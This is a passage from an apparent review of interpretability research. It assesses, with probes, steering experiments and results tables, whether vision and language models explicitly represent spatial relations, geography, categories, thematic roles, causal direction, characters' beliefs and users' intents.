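| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.4 | 17.8 | 28.5 |
| NegCLIP | 52.8 | 36.2 | 28.6 |
| Sentence-BERT (text only) | 56.0 | 44.8 | 41.6 |

Each column heading is an example of one prompt type, and the prompts within a type vary in their objects and relations. The first type is a baseline, since a failure there has nothing to do with relations. The larger CLIP loses almost two thirds of its baseline accuracy when the prompt adds a spatial relation, while NegCLIP loses less than a third. Training with hard negatives therefore preserves more of the relation in the caption's vector, though NegCLIP still can't match "left" and "right" to photographs.

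A single vector can hold this information. Kamath, Hessel and Chang trained a text encoder specifically for reconstruction, and 92.9 percent of the prompts in the last column could be recovered exactly from its 1,024 numbers per caption. So CLIP loses information because of how it was trained, not because it compresses each caption into a vector. However, the model that reconstructs the prompts is a powerful nonlinear decoder, so even perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the relation is explicit in the sense used here.

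Kamath and colleagues also tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word. When the reconstruction of either caption was wrong, the model failed to match both captions to their photographs 96 percent of the time. When both reconstructions were right, it still failed 59 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for random guessing. They conclude that a recoverable caption is necessary for matching but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker than it looks, because the test mixes relations with adjectives and verbs. Adjectives are easy both to reconstruct and to see, so reconstruction and matching would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

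### Can objective, data and pooling be told apart?

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) provides the best evidence on pooling because it compares models that use the same image encoder weights. It finds that language models connected to CLIP's image encoder do much better than CLIP itself on many fine-grained visual tasks. It attributes this gain to access to individual patches, the patches' position information, and the use of the question to weight the patches. A stronger text encoder was not enough to produce the gain. Generating text was not essential either, since some models that match images and texts by cosine similarity also did well after fine-tuning. For these tasks, how a model uses the patches matters more than whether it is finally trained to predict words.

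The captioner's lead on swapped captions is hard to attribute to the captioning loss, because the captioner also had access to individual patches. Testing a captioner that receives only pooled features would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of patch access. Tschannen and colleagues trained one whose decoder received just four averaged image vectors, but they reported only its object classification results. If such a model did well on swapped captions, training with the captioning loss must have encoded the relations in those four vectors, and a linear probe could then test whether they are explicit there.

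The role of the data is less settled. Toy models with a contrastive loss and a single image vector can learn left and right when twins are common. With photographs, adding relations and twins to the captions has not been enough so far. The toy results suggest varying the number of different objects that appear in twins without changing the number of images, which none of the experiments on photographs did.

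## Which concepts does next-token prediction make explicit, and are causal roles among them?

A language model can draw on the vectors of all the earlier tokens when it predicts the next word, so it can use a relation without storing it in a single vector, much as a captioner can with its patch features. The evidence that language models make explicit the attributes of a single thing, such as where a city lies, is older and stronger than the evidence for relations.

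### Places and dates

Researchers found directions for some attributes before modern language models existed. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learned one vector per word by predicting words from their neighbours. In its vector space, the step from "walk" to "walked" was parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes to Llama 2's activations on the names of places and historical figures, and could predict the places' latitude and longitude and the figures' dates.

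How impressive those predictions are depends on how well a probe could do without the language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calls this the floor, and measures it for places by predicting coordinates only from counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name. The floor matters most for locations within New York City, where the probe on Llama-2-7B explained only about 22 percent of the variance. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, because the largest model did best there. But the scores are also consistent with larger models simply making better use of clues in the names, such as the word "Brooklyn".

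Word co-occurrence is another simple source of geographic information, besides spelling. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector computed from how often it occurs near other words. Linear probes on the average of the vectors for the words in a place's name explained 47 percent of the variance in latitude and 53 percent in longitude. Deleting the directions associated with country names reduced the latitude score about three times as much as deleting those associated with random words. Most of the signal remained after every such deletion, so it doesn't depend on one kind of word.

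*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why word counts contain a map. Words for times or places co-occur with a frequency that depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space. Take the months, and let *c*(*d*) be the strength of association between two months *d* apart, the same in both directions. If we weight every month *j* by a cosine wave around the year and add up its associations with month *i*, we get

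$$\sum_{j} c(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}\,\sum_{d} c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}.$$

The last sum is a constant, so the table of associations only rescales the wave. Word-vector training keeps the patterns with the largest scale factors, and if association fades smoothly with distance, those are the slowest waves. These waves give each month a cosine and a sine as coordinates, which puts the months on a circle. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, and a linear probe can recover the date from it by combining slow waves with faster ones.

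The proof covers word vectors, but the paper finds the same shapes in larger language models. This result extends the earlier account of next-token training, which explained directions for choices between two tokens but not for a continuous quantity like latitude. It also makes the finding less surprising, because place and time can become explicit in any model that learns which names go together, whether or not the model uses them further.

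### Categories: readable but sometimes hard to steer

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe can read a category and whether the direction it uses affects the model's output. They used five hierarchies, such as the one from Tokyo to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, and kept only items that the models answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

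They estimated a linear map from the activation of a thing, such as "Tokyo", in an earlier layer to the activation of its category, such as "Japan", in a later layer. They then inverted the map to get a direction for each category in the earlier layer's activation space. To classify a thing, they chose the category whose direction had the largest dot product with the thing's activation. For places, they estimated the map on examples from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on examples from Asia and Africa. To steer a model, they subtracted the true category's direction at every layer and added another category's direction. They counted steering as successful if the new category became more probable than the true one.

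| Hierarchy | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B, steering | Qwen3 14B, accuracy | Qwen3 14B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For organisms, the two models differ by only 0.10 in accuracy but by 0.53 in steering. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the steering gap, since Sakata and colleagues chose each model's settings to do well on both measures. The larger model may store the category in several places, as in the networks Jiang studied, so that editing one copy leaves the others intact. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same size almost never worked (0.0014, compared with 0.56 for the fitted directions), so successful steering depends on the direction.

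Reading also transfers between hierarchies better than steering does. A map fitted on one hierarchy often predicted categories in another fairly well, but steering with it was usually much less effective there and almost never worked for some pairs of hierarchies. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the features that influence predictions lie in different subspaces for different hierarchies.

They then asked whether changing a city's country would also change its continent. In one case, they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. They take such results as partial evidence of a coherent hierarchy. However, in the condition where all three levels should change, Llama 3.1 8B changed the continent in 63 percent of cases and the country in only 30 percent. The continent therefore changed without the country in at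 least 33 percent of cases, so the model can't have worked out the continent from the new country in those cases. The direction from Japan to France may consist largely of the difference between Asia and Europe.

### When a concept becomes readable and when it affects the output

Pythia is a family of language models with public copies saved throughout training, which lets researchers track readability and use separately. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, through 19 saved copies of two Pythia models. It measured readability by a probe's selectivity, which is how much better the probe does on the concept than on a control task.

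They also measured how strongly the training loss bears on each concept. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation gives the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. If a concept occupies *k* of the *d* dimensions, a random subspace of that size would contain a share *k*/*d* of the squared gradient on average. With π as the share that the concept's own subspace contains, their measure is

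$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d},$$

minus the same quantity for the control task's subspace. They call it *Concept Energy*. The first peak came before the steepest rise in readability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. This suggests that the loss presses on a concept's directions before probes can read it well, but the order depends on what counts as the event. When Wang, Mallinar and colleagues instead used the step at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, it came first for only 4 concepts in each model.

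The study's clearest comparison with behaviour concerns subject-verb agreement, which determines whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In the smaller model, a probe's accuracy rose fastest around step 300 of 143,000, while the model's own grammatical choices improved fastest around step 1,400. This gap probably overstates how far the probe was ahead of the model's choices. The last word before the verb is enough to predict the answer with 84.7 percent accuracy, and the probe exceeded that only after roughly 1,000 steps, when it reached 93 percent. The probe therefore began to detect information beyond the last word not long before the model's choices improved.

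*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) makes the stronger claim that concepts become readable long before they become causal. Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. On four families of simple answer tasks, a linear probe could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onwards. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) The models' output took much longer to reflect that variable. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer score rose from 0.52 to 0.91 during training. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step.

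Steering improved the answer in one of the remaining five and made it worse in the other four, always within the first 2,000 steps. About two of the 48 combinations would have passed the threshold by chance, so these effects may not mean much. Xun's main result is that steering generally had no effect, which held at every steering strength tested.

It is less clear that the variables were concepts the models had learned. Xun tested no checkpoint from before step 1,000, and a probe might read the variable almost perfectly even from an untrained network if the prompt's wording reveals it. Xun also steered along only one direction at one layer. As with the birth years in Llama 2, a different direction for the same concept might have worked. Xun reports that activations came to extend up to 57 times further along the probe direction during training, while the effect of steering stayed tiny, and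 infers that the output depends less and less on the variable. But activations may have grown in many directions, and Xun does not compare the probe direction with random ones. A repeat on another family of models, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results.

A direction that can be read from a network's activations can even reduce the error it seems to explain. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage of training at which a 160-million-parameter model does worse than guessing on a forced-choice task because it copies a repeated word. A linear direction separates activations for repeated words from the others, but subtracting it once lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230.

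### Who did what to whom

In "the tiger punched the panther", the tiger is the *agent*, the one who acts, and the panther is the *patient*, the one acted upon. Linguists call these thematic roles. They differ from the grammatical subject and object. In "the tiger was punched by the panther", the tiger is still the subject but is now the patient.

A probe can find the relation in a sentence without finding which object has which role. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted probes to 10,000 sentences stating that one object is above, below, left or right of another. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the probes classified the relation accurately in all but the first few layers. But a probe can succeed by detecting the word "above" in the sentence, without any information about which object is on top.

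In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated the roles from words and grammar. They wrote 94 base sentences in which either person could plausibly be the agent, and made four variants of each.

| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different |
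| The author saved the lawyer | swapped | same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | swapped | different |

They used cosine similarity to compare each variant's vector with the base sentence's in four models from 2018 to 2023 (BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon). The vector was the activation at the final full stop, except in BERT, where it was the activation at the summary token. In all four models, "the author saved the lawyer" was closer to the base sentence than "the author was saved by the lawyer". People who rated the same pairs judged the second sentence to be closer.

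This shows which property dominates the vectors, but it doesn't show which properties a probe could read from them. Suppose a sentence vector has two coordinates, one for grammar that is either 3 or −3 and one for roles that is either 1 or −1. The base sentence is (3, 1), its passive is (−3, 1) and the role-swapped sentence is (3, −1). The base sentence then has a cosine of 0.8 with the role-swapped sentence and −0.8 with the passive, even though the second coordinate identifies the roles perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in trained networks, where some explicit features accounted for only about 5 percent of the variance.

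Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to look for roles in any subset of the activations. They used 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical structures, such as "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier to decide whether the roles in two sentences matched, using the difference between the sentences' vectors, and tested it on structures not in its training data. Its accuracy was mostly below 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

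A linear classifier may fail this test even if the roles are explicit. Suppose a coordinate is 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. An active and a passive sentence, each in both versions, form four pairs. Subtracting the passive's value from the active's gives 0 for the two matching pairs, and 2 and −2 for the mismatched ones. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so the classifier gets at most three of the four pairs right. Whether two sentences agree about the agent is an XOR label, like whether the dog-and-sofa image shows two matching objects. This ceiling may not apply exactly, because some test runs scored above 75 percent, which would be possible if the order of the sentences within a pair depended on their roles. A more direct probe would predict the agent from one vector.

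Attention weights gave better results. Each attention head computes these weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. Denning and colleagues applied a similar test to the weights between the content words, but only in BERT, because the other models' tokens can't draw on later ones. In one head, which reached 0.79, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most structures, wherever the two appeared in the sentence. BERT therefore computes something that tracks roles, at least for these sentences, and uses it to determine which vectors to combine.

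Information in attention weights is implicit by the definitions used here because it concerns pairs of tokens. Copying it to the full stop would also do little to improve prediction, since the model can attend to the earlier tokens if a later word depends on who saved whom. The experiments mainly used one token per sentence, though Denning and colleagues report similar results for an average over all tokens.

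Newer work finds more structure in the full stop. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) fitted separate linear probes for the subject, verb and object of simple sentences to the last-layer activation at the full stop, and all three were highly accurate. It explains this with an older idea, the tensor product representation. Each word has a vector *f* and each position in the sentence a vector *r*, and the sentence is the sum of their products:

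$$H = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}, \qquad H\, r_{\text{subject}} = f_{\text{subject}}.$$

The second equation holds when the position vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Reading out the subject is then a linear operation, and "dog bites man" has a different sum from "man bites dog", so one vector can explicitly store which word fills which slot. But these slots are grammatical. In a simple active sentence the subject is also the agent, and probes for the subject can't show whether the model would still identify the agent in a passive sentence.

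*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested semantic roles directly, using questions such as "Who took a walk?". It found individual neurons that respond selectively to agents, locations or times. Switching off the agent neurons impaired small models, but in large models these neurons interfered with the task. The time neurons mattered at every size. Larger models may therefore handle agents differently. However, agents in ordinary text tend to be grammatical subjects and people, so a model could rely on those cues instead of representing the role itself. The field still lacks an experiment that fits a linear probe for the agent's identity on active sentences with reversible roles, then tests it on passive sentences in a current model.

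### Which thing causes the other

One sentence is enough to tell that the tiger did the punching, but working out whether a story says smoking causes cancer or the reverse requires combining several statements. *Causal Tongue-Tie* tested this with CLADDER, a benchmark of short causal stories with yes/no questions. It used 80 prompts whose stories contradict common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, along with pairs of questions that swap cause and effect.

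A linear probe fitted only on stories that agree with common sense recovered the answer the story supports at least 96.9 percent of the time in every model, across sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own yes/no answers were right only 35 to 53 percent of the time.

The probe probably doesn't rely on associations between words. A probe that used the real-world link between smoking and cancer would be wrong on stories that reverse it. The actual probe also worked on another dataset with nonsense words, though only in some layers. Its accuracy on that dataset was 0.51 to 0.61 at layer 16, and the researchers chose layer 24 after seeing the results.

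Word order is harder to rule out. The researchers acknowledge that the question format partly gives away the answer, so the probe might only be detecting which thing the question names first. Even the smallest model scores near-perfectly, which is consistent with such a shallow cue. When the researchers rephrased the questions in five ways, probes worked within each phrasing, but probes fitted on one phrasing averaged only 0.672 on the others, and several were at chance. An explicit concept needs one function that works on new inputs, so the evidence for causal direction is mixed.

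A stricter set of stories separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's yes/no answers were both right every time, so these stories provide no example of a model that encodes the answer but fails to give it. When the probe was tested on a type of story absent from its training data, its accuracy fell to 0.083, while the model's answers stayed perfect. Such consistent errors mean the probe had learned something systematic, but not what the model uses to answer.

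The paper's interventions were meant to show whether the model uses the direction.

| Intervention on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, last block | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the main direction in which paired prompts differ | outputs for the pairs differ 96% less |
| Erase a random direction | almost no change |
| Erase everything a linear probe can read about the answer | outputs differ 22% less |
| Set the direction to its typical commonsense value | accuracy 0.51, up from 0.50 |
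| Copy the whole activation from a commonsense prompt | 24 of 42 wrong answers corrected |
| Copy the whole activation from a random prompt | 13 of 42 corrected |

The first result is weaker than it looks because the researchers had defined the direction as the main difference between paired activations, so removing it just before the output was bound to make the outputs more alike. The third row is more informative. Removing all the linear information about the answer had much less effect, which suggests that the first intervention mostly removed something else, such as information about the question's wording.

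Copying the whole activation after the last block does not test causal knowledge. At that point, the model computes its answer from the last token's activation alone, so it gives the answer to the prompt the activation was copied from. The 24 corrections are the cases where that answer happened to be right. Repeating the experiment in the middle layers, with prompt pairs that differ only in causal direction, would be a fairer test.

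The models did far better when they had to choose between two labelled options, one for each direction of cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got nearly all of these right. The correct option was always the first, so a preference for option A would produce the same result. That explanation is less likely because the same model chose option A less than 40 percent of the time when the options were worded as "yes" and "no". The wording of the question evidently has a large effect on what these models can express.

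### What the probe learns by itself

All of these results depend on separating what a model has learned from what its probe has learned. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) makes this possible by using text whose causes are known exactly. Its language model was trained on programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training example gave the first grid, the last grid and the program in between, but never the intermediate grids. Those hidden grids are the causes of the text the model is trained on, so the question is whether the model represents them.

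A probe that predicts the robot's position halfway through the commands might have learned the rules itself, from activations that only record the commands. To test for this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations the same but changed the rules so that "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move, and "move" means turn right. They relabelled every example to match and trained a new probe. The new rules are exactly as hard to learn as the old ones, so if the probe is still more accurate under the original rules, the advantage must come from what the language model learned.

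| Steps of the program | Probe accuracy (%) | Advantage over altered rules (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | 48–51 | 12–15 |
| 1–5 and 11–15 | 52–58 | 4–7 |

The ranges cover nonlinear probes with one and two hidden layers. Most of the accuracy in both rows came from the probe. Only the grids from steps 6 to 10 could appear in training, as the last grid of a shorter program. The model represents these steps better than the others, but without the control one would conclude the opposite.

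The remaining advantage is still good evidence that next-token training made the model represent some hidden causes. Linear probes also had an advantage over the altered rules, but they had the lowest accuracy throughout. Much of this information is therefore implicit.

The method doesn't work directly on a single yes/no question about causal direction. Swapping cause and effect would only exchange the two labels, and a linear probe could fit them equally well by changing the sign of its weights. Jin and Rinard had a similar problem when they swapped only left and right turns. The swap mostly mirrored the robot's path, and the measured advantage vanished. A test for language models would need stories with longer causal chains, in which a different rule produces a different pattern of answers.

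### Agents in images and video

Comparable evidence for vision models is missing. The caption benchmarks in earlier sections include some swaps of agent and patient, but mix them with changes to spatial relations and attributes, and none of the probing experiments isolates who acts on whom. A probe for agents in photographs could also rely on position or size, since the agent might usually stand on one side or be the larger figure.

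The mirror method of Mostajabdaveh and Zhou could remove the first of these. Mirroring an image of a dog chasing a cat swaps left and right, but the dog is still chasing the cat. Averaging the vectors of the image and its mirror image therefore preserves information about the agent, if the encoder has it, but cancels any component that a linear probe could use to tell the two versions apart. Researchers could fit a probe to such averages for scenes of dogs chasing cats and cats chasing dogs, with the animals' sizes varied, and test it on other pairs of animals. With video, they could also play a chase backwards as a further control, which keeps every frame but changes which animal seems to be following the other.

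## Are the beliefs and intentions of agents explicit in language models?

Thematic roles specify who chased whom, but not what the chaser wanted or knew. Researchers have also looked for such states of mind in language models, but they use words like "belief" and "intent" for three different things, each with its own kind of probe label.

| Whose state of mind | Example | What the probe predicts |
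|---|---|---|
| A character in a text | Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk | whether a statement is true from Noor's point of view |
| The writer of a message | someone shares a birdhouse and hopes for praise | whether the writer wants recognition or criticism |
| The model itself | an agent moves towards a goal square | what each square contains, or which move comes next |

In every case, the probe might succeed by using the topic, tone or sentence pattern instead. This objection is more serious for some labels and controls than for others.

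### What a character believes

Psychologists use false-belief stories, in which something changes while a character isn't looking, to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used such stories to probe Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. They added a statement about the pitcher's contents and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they fitted one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true in reality and another to predict whether it was true according to Noor's beliefs.

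| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True in reality | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | yes | no |
| no | oat milk | no | yes |

Many attention heads accurately predicted whether a statement was actually true. Most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether it was true from Noor's point of view, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy.

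These labels rule out the simplest shortcuts. Whether a statement is true for Noor depends on the XOR of whether it is actually true and whether she saw the swap, so a linear probe can read the label only if the model has already combined the two facts. The model might still have used a rule such as "if the character doesn't see the change, pick whatever the story mentioned first".

Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads towards "true for the character, false in reality". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 0.33 to 0.66, while steering in random directions left it at 0.33. Its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 0.95 to 0.85. In DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, false-belief accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.74, but the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. Much of the effect in DeepSeek was probably a general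 shift towards the outdated answer. The directions also improved false-belief accuracy on two related tasks, such as predicting what the character would do next.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take in video. The agents in the videos move between rooms and can't see past closed doors. Linear probes on attention heads again separated the labels, from the middle layers onwards. However, an example was labelled "true" only if both the viewpoint and the belief were right, and "false" otherwise. A probe could therefore succeed partly by detecting a wrong viewpoint, without any information about the belief.

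### A belief or an outdated copy

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked how a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts. A typical prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The two sentences in the prompt come in random order, so the model can't reliably answer correctly by repeating the last colour.

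Steele and colleagues copied the contents of small subspaces of the activations from one prompt to another, looking for subspaces that changed the model's answer. The subspace that controlled answers about the believed colour also controlled answers about the real colour, with 87 to 95 percent of its usual effect. This subspace therefore holds a colour but doesn't determine whether it is the believed or the real one.

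A different subspace, at the last token of the question, controls whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. Steele and colleagues copied its contents from a prompt about Anna's belief into a prompt that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then gave the believed colour from the prompt it was answering every time, and never the colour from the other prompt. Deleting this subspace in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

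At the colour words, a linear probe distinguished believed from real colours perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from layer 1 onwards. It probably detected the nearby words "believes" and "in reality", so relying on it would have pointed to the wrong place. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model looks up the right colour when a question requires it. As with the truck's blinkers, the answer may become explicit at the last token only because the prompt asks for it.

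*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides the strongest test of whether any of this concerns belief. It compares false-belief stories with two kinds of prompt that don't involve a mind. In one, someone photographs a food truck before it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. In the other, a Python program changes a list after making either a separate copy, which keeps the old value, or a second name for the same list, which doesn't.

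Sahin and colleagues copied the output of each attention head in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct between prompts and measured how far the answer shifted. The same heads mattered for all three tasks, which involved beliefs, photographs and code. Across heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.90 with those for code. They then used directions from each task to steer the model's answers about beliefs.

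| Source of the steering direction | Shift in answers about beliefs (logits, relative to random directions) |
|---|---|
| Belief stories | 20.9 |
| Photographs | 23.2 |
| Python code | 15.6 |

A direction that seems to represent "this character is mistaken" may therefore represent only "this record is out of date". In the terms of Pohl and colleagues, such a direction would be sensitive to false belief but not specific to it. The human brain seems to distinguish the two, since one region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

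The sentence pattern remains a partial explanation, because the outdated answer in the belief and photograph stories is always the place mentioned first. The programs vary its position, and the heads' outputs there depended mainly on whether the program made a copy. Transfer from belief stories to code was weaker than transfer from code to belief stories, with directions from the stories having 36 percent of the usual effect. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs. A character's beliefs can be read from these models and changed, but nobody has isolated a direction that responds to beliefs and not to old photographs.

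### What the writer of a message wants

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether language models encode whether a user sharing a finished object, such as a birdhouse, wants praise or criticism. It uses 120 messages, two for each of 60 objects. Both messages about the birdhouse end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now", but an earlier clause signals the intent, such as "I'm proud of this one" for praise or "Be blunt" for criticism. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, fitted a linear probe on seven pairs using the activation just before the model's reply, and tested it on the eighth pair.

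| Test | Probe accuracy | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent, new phrasing, six models | 1.00 | about 0.5 |
| Both versions contain a request ("just celebrate this with me") | 0.90–1.00 | 0.69 |
| Intent only implied ("it's going in my portfolio") | 0.87–0.95 | 0.65 |
| Implied intent, fitted on warm messages and tested on neutral ones | 0.63–0.83 | not reported |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The identical ending prevents the probe from using the last words directly, but the model's activation there still depends on the earlier clause and could carry its tone. The word-count classifier is also a weak baseline. It treats "flaws" and "faults" as unrelated, so it would fail on new phrasings even if all the critical ones had the same blunt tone. An average of ordinary word vectors would be a better baseline, since such averages can predict even a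 city's latitude.

The last row tests the objection about tone most directly. Kwon crossed warm and neutral messages with the two intents so that warmth was useless as a cue, and the probe still beat guessing. The intents were perfectly separable within each tone, so the drop in the probe's performance when the tone changes means the best direction for intent shifts with context. Intent is explicit here by the definition used throughout, but a single linear function generalizes only moderately well to new situations.

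Models don't always act on the sender's intent. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct withheld unrequested feedback only 65 percent of the time. Two other models behaved similarly, while the remaining three withheld it 82 to 93 percent of the time. A direct instruction about the sender's intent raised Qwen's rate to 93 percent, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 percent.

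Steering along a direction for intent raised the rate to 98 percent. Kwon takes this as evidence that the model encodes the intent but doesn't use it by default. But the same steering made the model withhold criticism that senders had asked for: it gave feedback on 7 percent of those messages, down from 77 percent. The direction therefore mostly suppresses feedback, at least in the two Qwen models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, feedback on these messages fell less, from 68 percent to 42 percent. Kwon answers that the direction is nearly perpendicular to one fitted to the feedback itself, but two such directions can still have the same effect on the output.

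Results were weaker for another contrast, between wanting support and wanting a solution. Probes scored 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for word counts, but steering worked no better than it did with random directions.

### What the model itself is pursuing

Researchers can define a model's own goals by its behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how readily a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) added probes to behavioural tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that reasons in text before answering, to move through a grid of walls and open squares to a goal square.

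The main probe received an activation and a square's coordinates *x* and *y*, and predicted what the square contained. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was 39 percent accurate and a small nonlinear network 76 percent. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its map nonlinearly, but the linear probe could never have located the goal. Its margin for "goal" over "open square" has the form

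$$m(a, x, y) = w\cdot a + ux + vy + b.$$

The difference between the margins of two squares is *u*(*x* − *x*′) + *v*(*y* − *y*′), which doesn't contain the activation *a*. The probe therefore ranks the squares in the same order for every grid, wherever the goal is.

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they fitted a linear probe to predict a simpler label, whether the goal lay to the left or right of the agent. At selected tokens in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, the probe was correct 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The goal's rough direction is therefore explicit at those tokens, although it may already have appeared in the reasoning, and it often coincides with the agent's next move.

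In both experiments, "goal" means a location given in the prompt. A probe that finds this location shows that the model has processed the prompt, not that it is pursuing anything, and a probe trained on the same labels couldn't detect an intent to deceive. Arghal and colleagues also tried to predict the model's moves. Their probe, a small transformer, predicted the next move with 42 percent accuracy before the model had reasoned and 66 percent afterwards. This is closer to detecting an intention, though a very short-term one.

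When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned from games that keys are worth collecting. Collecting keys is the experiment's best candidate for a goal of the model's own, but the probes didn't cover it. A probe for the key's value to the model, fitted on useful keys and tested on useless ones, would be a more relevant test of goals than a probe for the contents of squares.

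### The gap between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a single model's knowledge from its preferences. Their probes predicted the agent's position, whether it held a key and whether a door was open. On unseen states, the linear probe for the key was always right before the model began reasoning. But the prompt included whether the agent had the key, so the probe only had to recover information from the model's input.

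They inferred preferences from the model's moves by fitting a value *g* to each state, so that moves into high-value states would be more likely. If *s*ₐ is the state that move *a* leads to, the gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[g(s_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}[g(s_a)],$$

averaged over the states that the probes consider possible. It is zero when the model makes the move that its decoded belief and inferred values favour. After reasoning, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27, while the decoded position became less certain.

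The inferred values are a weak basis for this result. They predicted 29 percent of unseen moves before reasoning and 45 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the model's own moves, so the gap would shrink if those moves became more predictable, even if the model used its beliefs no better.

Direct questions give clearer evidence. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning to ask for its preferred move and to ask six questions about its current state. In 161 cases, the preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these the model still answered all six questions correctly. In three examples, it reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way.

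They also tested what controls the model's choice of move. When they replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the move that fitted the new text had an average probability of at least 0.60, and the original move had at most 0.17. Steering activations along a direction for a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 percent of cases, the same as a random direction. Replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in 21 percent of cases. When a model reasons in text, much of its current plan may therefore be in that text, spread over many tokens. Such a plan would be implicit even when a probe can read the next move from one vector.

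### What next-token training supplies

Of the three kinds of intent, the writer's has the simplest evidence from base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. Kwon's probe for stated intent reached 0.99 on the base versions of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as after instruction training. This fits the incentive argument, since a model can predict replies better if it encodes what the writer wants. But recent base models have probably also seen many chat transcripts, so the result doesn't show that training on ordinary prose would be enough for a model to encode intent.

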